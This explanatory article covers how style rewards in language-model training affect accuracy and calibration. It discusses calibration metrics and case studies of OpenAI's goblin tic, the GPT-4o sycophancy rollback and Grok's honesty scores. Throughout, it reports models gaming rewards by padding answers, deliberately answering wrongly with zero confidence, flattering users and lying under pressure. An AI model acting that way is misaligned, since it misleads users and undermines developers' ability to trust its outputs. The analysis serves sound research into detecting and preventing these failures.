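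- **Cold training:** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a direct, neutral style. The change in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease.
- **Prompting:** Telling three of the original models to be warm, without training them, also increased errors, but by less and not as consistently.

The cold models are the best evidence that warmth reduced accuracy, because they went through the same kind of training without the same loss of accuracy. But the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. Validating someone's feelings is close to agreeing with them, so warmth without validation might do less harm.

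In four of the five models, MMLU scores stayed stable even though accuracy fell. The same thing happened under the length penalty. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a style reward is safe.

The study used supervised training, in which the model imitates examples, so it doesn't test a style reward. It shows that style and accuracy are linked in these models, so changing one can change the other even when the facts in the examples stay the same. A warmth reward could reduce accuracy less than this training did, since a main reward can penalize errors at the same time. It could also reduce accuracy more, because the policy can keep finding answers warmer than any example.

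### Rewards for factual accuracy can be gamed too

Policies can also game a factual accuracy term in the combined reward, and not only by adding true but irrelevant claims. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023), a model rewarded for factual explanations began to repeat itself. When the researchers added a reward for varied vocabulary, it began to leave explanations unfinished.

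*Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a more successful combination. If an answer has the required format, its reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · q

The first term is close to precision. The second rewards detail, but each extra true claim adds less than the one before. In the third, q is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to stop the policy from changing the subject. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

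The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights. The table gives averages over the six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the new model's answers to the original's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | True claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
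| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and quality (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision and detail together produced the highest precision and many more true claims than before training, but also the lowest win rate. The policy had padded its answers with general facts barely related to the question. Developers can detect a model that says less by counting its true claims, but they also need a measure of relevance to detect this kind of padding.

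Rewarding precision alone didn't make these answers less detailed, although it did with the Qwen model. The + 1 in the formula may be part of the reason. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 1/2 and an answer with 50 claims scores 50/51, so very short answers score poorly. The truthfulness reward for the Qwen model was a plain average, which gives both answers the same score.

The last row shows that too large a weight can bring the problem back. Going from 20 true claims to 40 adds 0.67λ to the reward. At λ = 0.01 that is about 0.007, far less than the 0.1 added by a better answer. At λ = 0.1 it is 0.067, two thirds of the gain from a better answer, and the win rate fell below 50% again.

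A reward for covering a list of required points has the opposite weakness from a precision reward, because adding text can raise the score but never lower it. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a precision term that requires each part of an answer to be necessary and factually correct. It reports a better balance between coverage and overall quality than other methods of this kind.

A developer who trains on a factuality reward needs a different checker for the final test, because the policy may have learned to exploit the first one's mistakes. The Llama researchers trained with a faster version of VeriScore and tested with the original, which uses different language models to extract and verify claims. They also used a small Llama model to judge quality in training and GPT-4o in testing. But both versions of VeriScore follow the same steps, so a policy could still exploit a shared weakness,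 such as reliance on unreliable web pages that appear to support a false claim.

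## Checking calibration

A style reward can harm calibration without changing accuracy, so developers have to measure calibration separately. They can also reward calibration directly, but some rewards meant to improve it teach the model to give wrong answers.

### The same accuracy with less reliable confidence

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on question A and 20% of the time on question B. It words its answer confidently 90% of the time on A and 20% of the time on B, whether or not that answer is right. If users ask the two questions equally often, 55% of all answers are right, compared with 77.3% of the confidently worded ones.

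A developer then rewards confident wording with w/β = 2. Under the ideal policy, the odds of confident wording rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The share of confident answers rises from 90% to 98.5% on A and from 20% to 64.9% on B. Accuracy stays at 55% because tone and correctness have zero covariance within each question. But only 62.2% of the confident answers are now right, and confidently wrong answers have risen from 12.5% to 30.9% of all answers.

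Most of the harm comes from question B, which the model usually gets wrong. The model was already confident about A nearly every time, so most of the added confidence had to be on B.

### Three measures and what each one misses

Suppose the same model states its confidence as a number, and the developer asks it 50 questions like A and 50 like B. The table compares three ways the model might state its confidence.

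| Stated confidence on A and B | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 20% | 0 | 0.125 | 0.85 |
| 99% and 80% | 0.345 | 0.309 | 0.85 |
| 55% and 55% | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. For the second row, ECE is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.99| + 0.5 × |0.20 − 0.80| = 0.345. As the last row shows, a model can get a perfect ECE of 0 by giving every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy, but that confidence doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt.

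ECE also ignores direction, so it helps to report average confidence minus accuracy too, which is positive for an overconfident model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that ECE depends on the choice of bins and is statistically biased. With 100 answers in a bin and a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone produces an average gap of almost 0.04 between confidence and accuracy, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. The developer should therefore test every policy on the same number of questions and use the same binning rule.

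The Brier score is the average of (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. For answers that share one stated confidence q and have a true accuracy of p, it equals

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

In the second row, this gives 0.098 for A and 0.52 for B, with an average of 0.309. The first term measures miscalibration, but the second depends only on accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 99% confidence scores 0.098, much better than the 0.25 of a calibrated model that is right half the time and always states 50%. A style reward that makes answers both more accurate and more overconfident may therefore improve the Brier score.

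AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The 55 right and 45 wrong answers form 2,475 pairs. In the first row, the right answer has the higher confidence in 1,800 pairs and ties in 625, so AUROC is (1,800 + 312.5) / 2,475 = 0.85. It is the same in the second row because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. A style reward that inflates every stated confidence without changing the order therefore does not change AUROC. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) calls this insensitivity "calibration blindness".

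### Probabilities, numbers and wording

All three measures need a confidence for each answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe three sources for it. The first is the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens, such as the probability of "B" on a multiple-choice question. The second is a number the model states when asked. The third is behavior, which includes hedging and refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated by one of these and badly by another, and ordinary users usually see only the wording of the answer.

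A style reward directly changes the model's wording. It also changes the numbers the model states if the classifier scores them, or if a habit learned in wording carries over to numbers, as may have happened under the length penalty. The probabilities the model assigns to the answer options can change too, but only as a side effect.

Some evidence suggests that a model's wording can change separately from its underlying uncertainty. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction in a model's hidden state controls how uncertain it sounds. That direction correlated only moderately with how uncertain the model was about the meaning of its answer. Adjusting the direction while the model wrote cut confident false answers to short questions by about 30%.

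Wording is also the hardest of the three to turn into a number. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each model at least uses phrases like "I think" at a consistent level of internal confidence. For every sentence with a given phrase, they sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted it. They treated fewer contradictions as higher confidence. They then used the average confidence for each phrase to predict the confidence of new sentences with that phrase. For 13 models, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets.

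The models ranked the phrases fairly consistently from one dataset to another, but much of this came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A developer should therefore compare hedged answers with unhedged ones and not assign 70% to "I think" and 60% to "probably". One way to do this is:

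1. Have each trained policy answer the short questions from the accuracy check in its normal style.
2. Have a judge that doesn't see the known answers sort the responses into confident, hedged and declined.
3. Report the size and accuracy of each group, next to those of the zero-weight policy.
4. Split the questions by how often the zero-weight policy gets them right, and check that hedging is still more common on the hard ones.
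5. Ask for a numerical confidence in a separate run, and calculate ECE, the Brier score and AUROC from it.

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports they checked on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### A direct test with certainty words

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for sounding certain and then measured its calibration. The training prompts suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for disagreeing, and earned 0.2 for anything else. A second reward, for certainty, was the share of 11 listed words and phrases, such as "definitely" and "no doubt", that appeared in the answer, capped at 0.5.

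After 750 training steps, Sahoo tested the model on 1,000 MMLU questions. ECE had risen from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Accuracy had fallen from 55.6% to 54.9%.

This result is only weak evidence about whether rewarding certainty words is safe, because Sahoo measured only the probabilities of the options A to D, before the model had written anything. A policy could learn to write "absolutely" in every answer without changing those probabilities. Sahoo also didn't check whether the trained model agreed with users more often or used more certainty words, so the training may have had little effect on either. Before training, the model corrected the user in two of three sampled cases.

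The agreement reward was crude as well. An answer counted as agreeing if it contained the suggested answer and none of the listed disagreement words, such as "wrong" or "incorrect". If a user suggested Keanu Reeves as the painter of a picture, the reply "Keanu Reeves is an actor, not a painter" would have received the full point. Each certainty word was worth only about 0.09 points, while the difference between agreeing and disagreeing was 2 points.

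Even for token probabilities, the test was too small to rule out real harm. The confidence intervals are consistent with a true rise in ECE of roughly 0.04, and Sahoo estimates that detecting a rise of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The experiment does suggest that a short run with this reward doesn't severely damage calibration on multiple-choice questions.

Sahoo also argues that the reward did lasting damage, because after a correction fitted on 200 questions, the rewarded model's ECE was still 0.042, compared with 0.037 for a model fine-tuned on correct answers. But the original model, which had never received the reward, had an ECE of 0.060 after correction, so the remaining error isn't evidence of damage.

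### Reward models that favor high numbers

The main reward can also teach overconfidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a stated confidence from 0 to 10 to answers from a reward-model benchmark. Between two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently favored the one with the higher stated confidence, whether the answer was good or bad. Fein and colleagues used swap tests to show that more recent reward models still penalize hedged answers.

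Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model to prefer a high number on the better answer of each pair and a low number on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, has the reward model score the rest, and then adjusts that score:

reward = r + 2 · (r − average r) · (q − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence line, the average is a running average of past scores, and q is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher confidence raises the reward for an answer that scores above average and lowers it for one that scores below. Neither method requires knowing which answers are true.

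The table shows results for Llama3-8B when it answered without reasoning first. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 41.1 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| PPO | 76.4 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 46.5 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| PPO, with prompts asking for confidence | 77.5 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 44.1 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
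| PPO-M | 77.1 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 47.0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| PPO-C | 77.0 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 44.6 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their Llama results it lowered ECE in 9 of 12 comparisons, usually while raising accuracy. The harm is clearer in the third row, where a quarter of the single-turn training prompts included a request for a confidence score and the unrepaired reward model scored the replies. In that row, AUROC on CommonsenseQA fell almost to chance. A developer who starts asking for confidence during training should therefore check how the stated confidence affects the main reward.

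Both repairs lowered ECE, but neither made confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. PPO-C's AUROC on TruthfulQA was slightly below chance. PPO-C also gives no incentive to state 70% confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being right. Its reward adjustment is linear in the stated confidence q, so the best q is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the expected score is above average.

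### Paying for honest confidence

A proper scoring rule provides that incentive because it gives the best average score to someone who states their true probability. The Brier score, where lower is better, is one example. Someone who believes the probability is p but states q expects a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest at q = p.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, turned this into a training method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

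R = a − (q − a)²

A right answer stated with 80% confidence earns a reward of 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64. If an answer stated with confidence q has probability p of being right, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. They removed relevant passages from two thirds of the questions so the model would often lack information. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets. For comparison, they trained a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were right.

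| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, second model gives confidence | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model trained with the correctness reward alone had 63% accuracy on HotpotQA and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, the same ECE it would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated this error with almost the same accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets, its ECE still averaged 0.21, so a developer can't assume that calibration learned on one kind of question will hold on another.

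Part of the gain came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Without it, answers shrank from 249 tokens to 113, and ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. A brevity reward that cuts out this analysis could undo some of the gain.

A style reward for confidence interferes with RLCR more directly. If the style score is the stated confidence q, with weight w, the average reward becomes p² − (q − p)² + w·q, which is highest at q = p + w/2. At w = 0.2, the model maximizes its reward by overstating its confidence by 10 percentage points on every question, up to the limit of 100%. RLCR also scores confidence only by the stated number, so a model could state 40% and still write "definitely" in its answer.

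### When a calibration reward pays for wrong answers

A model can also become well calibrated by answering wrongly on purpose and stating 0% confidence. This strategy earns the most reward if calibration is rewarded too strongly compared with being right. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens.

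They describe a reward by two functions, f(c) for a right answer with stated confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. A model that tries its best and is honest about its chance c of being right earns, on average,

c · f(c) + (1 − c) · g(c)

This amount must never fall as c rises, or the model could earn more by lowering its own chance of being right. Tan and colleagues prove that a scheme with smooth f and g is safe exactly when it meets three conditions:

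1. The slopes of f and g satisfy f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c at every c, which makes honesty the best policy.
2. That shared ratio is never positive, so confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one.
3. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The third condition is easy to break. Multiplying the Brier penalty in RLCR's reward by k gives f(c) = 1 − k(1 − c)² and g(c) = −kc². The first two conditions hold for any positive k. At zero confidence, a right answer earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the scheme is safe only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.12 if it gives its best answer and states 30%, but it can earn 0 by writing nonsense and stating 0%. With k = 1, the best answer averages 0.09, which is more than the 0 for nonsense.

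Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on several such rewards. The table shows its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with passages removed. The logarithmic reward is 1 + ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

| Reward | Safe? | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| With Brier penalty, k = 1 | Yes | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
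| With Brier penalty, k = 2 | No | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| With logarithmic penalty | No | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Brier penalty alone | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With k = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Late in training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The same reward did almost no harm on one math dataset but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, so a trial on a single dataset can miss the problem.

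The logarithmic penalty is dangerous because ln(c) has no lower limit, so a right answer stated with very low confidence can lose any number of points. A smaller weight and a minimum confidence fix the problem. With the penalty divided by ln 202, about 5.3, the scheme is safe for confidences above 1/203, and accuracy in the experiment stayed close to accuracy under the correctness reward.

A reward for correctness alone also counts as safe, but only because it ignores confidence. Even a scheme that strictly meets the conditions can train badly. One that combined a linear and a logarithmic term cut accuracy on easy problems in the second mathematics set from 53% to 33%. Developers should therefore compare their policy's accuracy with that of one trained on correctness alone, separately for easy and hard questions.

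Safe schemes also differ in whether they penalize overconfidence or underconfidence more. With k = 1, the penalty for overstating confidence by 10 points is the same as for understating it by 10. Tan and colleagues constructed other safe schemes that penalize one direction more, and the models trained on them generally erred in the other direction. For a medical product, a developer might choose a scheme that penalizes overconfidence more.

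### Rewarding hedging as a style

If rewarding confident wording makes a model overconfident, a developer might try to correct this by rewarding hedging. The table uses the two-question example to compare the original model with one rewarded for confident wording and one rewarded equally strongly for hedging. AUROC is calculated using wording as a two-level confidence score.

| | Hedging rewarded | No style reward | Confidence rewarded |
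|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that hedge (%) | 70.9 | 45.0 | 18.3 |
| Accuracy of confident answers (%) | 86.1 | 77.3 | 62.2 |
| Accuracy of hedged answers (%) | 42.3 | 27.8 | 22.8 |
| AUROC of wording | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Confident answers become more reliable when the developer rewards hedging, but the model now hedges on 45% of its answers to question A, which it gets right 90% of the time. A hedge used to mean that the answer was probably wrong, but it is now a much weaker sign of error. After either reward, wording is a worse guide to whether an answer is right. A strong enough reward for hedging would make the model hedge on everything, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also count as a calibration failure.

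Hedging can also be a way to avoid being wrong. A caption that calls a car "red or orange" is harder to fault than one that calls it red. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training image-captioning models that discourages this by allowing each caption a number of ambiguous phrases based on its length, then cutting the reward for each additional one.

Rewarding "I don't know" has a similar problem, though its effect is easier to predict. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and declining earns u, the model scores higher on average by declining whenever its chance of being right is below u. Setting u too high makes the model decline questions it would usually get right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining can greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance,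 particularly in larger models.

A reward for wording can improve calibration only if it depends on whether the answer is right, which a style classifier doesn't check. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes tests that state a confidence threshold t and penalize wrong answers so that guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. A developer could apply the same idea to tone by keeping the main reward for correctness and adding 1 point for a confident right answer, −3 for a confident wrong one, and nothing for a hedged answer. Confident wording then earns more than hedging on average only if the chance of being right is above 75%. In the two-question example, it earns an average of 0.6 on A and −2.2 on B, so the model should be confident about A and hedge on B.

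Errors in the correctness check shift this threshold. If the checker passes a random 20% of wrong answers, confidence starts to raise the expected reward at a 69% chance of being right.

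## Finding and fixing a faulty style reward after training

A style reward can pass all of its developer's checks and still cause a habit in the model that only users notice. The developer then has to trace the habit back to the reward. OpenAI has published accounts of two such investigations, one about goblins and one about flattery.

### The goblin case

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more in their metaphors. No test score or training metric showed the habit. In November 2025, after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look alarming at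 the time, and the company found the cause only after a bigger one with GPT-5.4.

The second investigation started by looking at where the word appeared. "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it. If the model had picked up the word from an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

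Part of the explanation was the personality's instructions, which included enthusiasm about truth and critical thinking, but also playful language and enjoyment of the world's strangeness. A model might follow them by mentioning goblins even if no reward favored the word, so the investigators still had to find out whether training contributed.

They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning. For each reward, they compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of answers containing neither. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

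That figure counts datasets, so it doesn't measure how strong the preference was. The comparison also can't prove that the words themselves raised the reward, because answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways. A swap test that replaced each mention of a goblin with an ordinary comparison could settle this.

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers given under the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the mentions came from other answers. It therefore tracked the word during training, with and without the instructions, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The covariance rule does not account for this kind of carry-over between prompts.

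OpenAI's account of the case shows a style spreading but doesn't measure whether accuracy fell, and a goblin metaphor can appear in a true answer as easily as in a false one. But a habit that does affect calibration, such as leaving out "I think", might spread in the same way. It would be harder to notice because there would be no odd word to spot.

### Comparing scores one reward at a time

Other developers can use the same method if they save the answers from training along with each reward's separate score:

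1. Write a detector for the habit. A word list is enough for goblins, but missing hedges need a judge.
2. Find the prompts for which some answers have the habit and others don't.
3. For each reward and each prompt, subtract the average score of the answers without the habit from the average score of those with it. Then average these differences over the prompts.
4. Multiply each reward's difference by its weight.
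5. Repeat for each dataset, since a reward may favor the habit only on some tasks.

In this invented example, a model has started to overuse certainty words such as "definitely".

| Reward | Weight | Average score with the habit | Average score without it | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 1 | 1.42 | 1.45 | −0.03 |
| Personality | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.62 | +0.08 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
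| Combined | | | | +0.04 |

Only the personality reward favors the habit, but at a weight of 0.5 it outweighs the other two rewards. At a weight below 0.25, the combined difference would be negative, and training would tend to make certainty words rarer. If the main reward had favored certainty words instead, changing the style weight might not help, and the developer would have to repair the main reward, for example by projecting the bias out of the reward model.

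The comparison requires both answers that have the habit and answers that don't. Almost every answer may have it by the end of training, so answers saved early in the run are the most useful.

### How reused data keeps a habit alive

Developers often train a new model to imitate answers that an older one wrote, which is a form of supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI describes how it can turn a small preference in a reward into a loop:

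1. A reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers the model produces during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on them uses the word even more readily.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also showed that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were relevant.

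The KL penalty doesn't break this loop. If the fine-tuned model becomes the reference policy for the next round of reinforcement learning, the penalty discourages moving away from a model that already overuses the word. Removing the faulty reward stops encouraging the word, but nothing then reduces its use unless another reward disfavors it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. Retiring the personality could remove only about two thirds of the mentions, because the rest came from answers without it. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored creatures, and it filtered creature words out of the training data.

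These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality, but even without that personality it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. The fine-tuning data are one likely reason. OpenAI's account doesn't separate their effect from that of reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

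### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward to GPT-4o's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings measure approval, and a user may press thumbs-down because an answer is wrong or because it is unwelcome. Although this reward was not a style classifier, the case shows what can happen when a developer adds a second reward to one that was working.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback when it tried to improve the model's default personality. The resulting answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they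 had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Changes that are safe separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.3 points higher. Adding one signal leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.2, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, even though the main reward's weight hasn't changed.

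OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs reward. The explanation is plausible, but the company hasn't shown how much of the flattery came from that reward rather than from the other changes.

Several kinds of checks failed to stop the release:

| Check | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Results were generally good, and no test required for release tracked sycophancy |
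| Trial with a small share of users | The users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' approval |
| Safety tests | They focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress |

Another weakness of the user trial was that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. A model trained to earn approval should do well on those ratings, so the trial's good result was weak evidence that the reward was sound.

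The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. OpenAI had already promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several personalities, which later included "Nerdy".

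### Reports from other developers

Few developers publish how style training affected accuracy or honesty. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at least names the risk of reward hacking. For tasks without a checkable answer, a version of the model compared pairs of its own answers against written criteria, which included clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Two further rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, barred answers from opening with a compliment to the user and from explaining why they were good.

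The second rule is a sensible defense against a policy that praises its own work. But according to the report's limitations section, the rules also prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the criteria favor a single decisive answer. The section warns that the model may therefore overstate its certainty when a question is ambiguous. This warning is not a measured result, but a developer with similar criteria could measure the effect with the swap test for hedging.

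xAI has published numbers, though they are hard to interpret. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the announcement of a new model, describes large-scale reinforcement learning to improve style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, with other AI models as judges. In blind comparisons on live traffic, users preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous model 64.78% of the time. But xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows that it did worse than Grok 4 on tests of honesty and sycophancy. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives results for a later model, shown here for its single-agent version.

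| Measure (lower is better) | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty under pressure | 0.43 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.27 |
| Sycophancy on factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19–0.23 | 0.04 |
| Validation of users' delusions | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Calibration error | 0.58 | – | 0.19 |

The ranges cover Grok 4.1 with and without reasoning before it answers. MASK, the honesty test, checks whether a model's answer in a situation where lying would be useful conflicts with the belief it states when asked separately. The test has 1,000 questions, so chance could explain a rise from 0.43 to 0.46 but would not easily explain a rise to 0.49. The sycophancy rate rose more, roughly tripling.

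xAI gives no cause for either increase, so the personality training may not be to blame. The same release included training meant to reduce lying and sycophancy, and xAI reports in the card that this training worked. That could be true even though the final rates were higher than Grok 4's, because they might have been higher still without it. Measuring the effect of the style rewards would require comparing Grok 4.1 with a version trained without them.

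Factual accuracy may even have improved. xAI reports that Grok 4.1 without reasoning made significantly fewer factual errors than Grok 4 Fast when both could search the web. However, the company had trained specifically to reduce such errors, and the comparison is with a different model from the one in the table. A model can become less honest under pressure while becoming more accurate with web search.

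For Grok 4.20, xAI had a language model judge how severe any undesirable behavior was and lowered the reward accordingly. xAI links the model's better handling of delusions to training against sycophancy, but says only that the gain in honesty was "possibly due to improved instruction-following". On a second sycophancy test, which compared the model's replies to users who held opposite beliefs, the score hardly changed, from 0.36 for Grok 4 to 0.35 for Grok 4.20. A developer who had run only the first, factual test would have overestimated the improvement.

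The calibration result is also ambiguous. An overconfident model's calibration error can fall because it states lower confidence or because it answers more questions correctly, and xAI reports only the error. The improvement in following instructions also made the model easier to misuse. When system prompts encouraged misuse, its violation rate was 0.32, compared with 0.16 for Grok 4.

Later scores aren't comparable with these. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5, uses a corrected version of MASK that doesn't count obvious role-playing as lying. Some of the lies counted in the earlier results may have been role-play. A developer who trains a model to have a vivid personality should check whether its apparent lies are role-play before concluding that the training made it dishonest.

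### What a prompt instruction can and cannot fix

OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins. Retraining the model would have taken too long, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, is never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's request clearly calls for it.

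Such an instruction takes effect at once and suits a habit that is easy to name. But it doesn't change the trained model, so it works only where it is present. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back in its answers. The instruction also doesn't remove tainted examples already in the training data, and answers the model writes without it can add more.

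A prompt is less likely to repair accuracy or calibration. It can't restore knowledge the model has lost, and an instruction to hedge when unsure helps only if the model can still tell its doubtful answers from its reliable ones. Otherwise the model may hedge on both. A developer who relies on such an instruction should rerun the earlier test questions with it in place.

Restoring the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is a safer temporary fix when that version is known to be sound, but it also removes any other improvements from the update.

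### The order of repair

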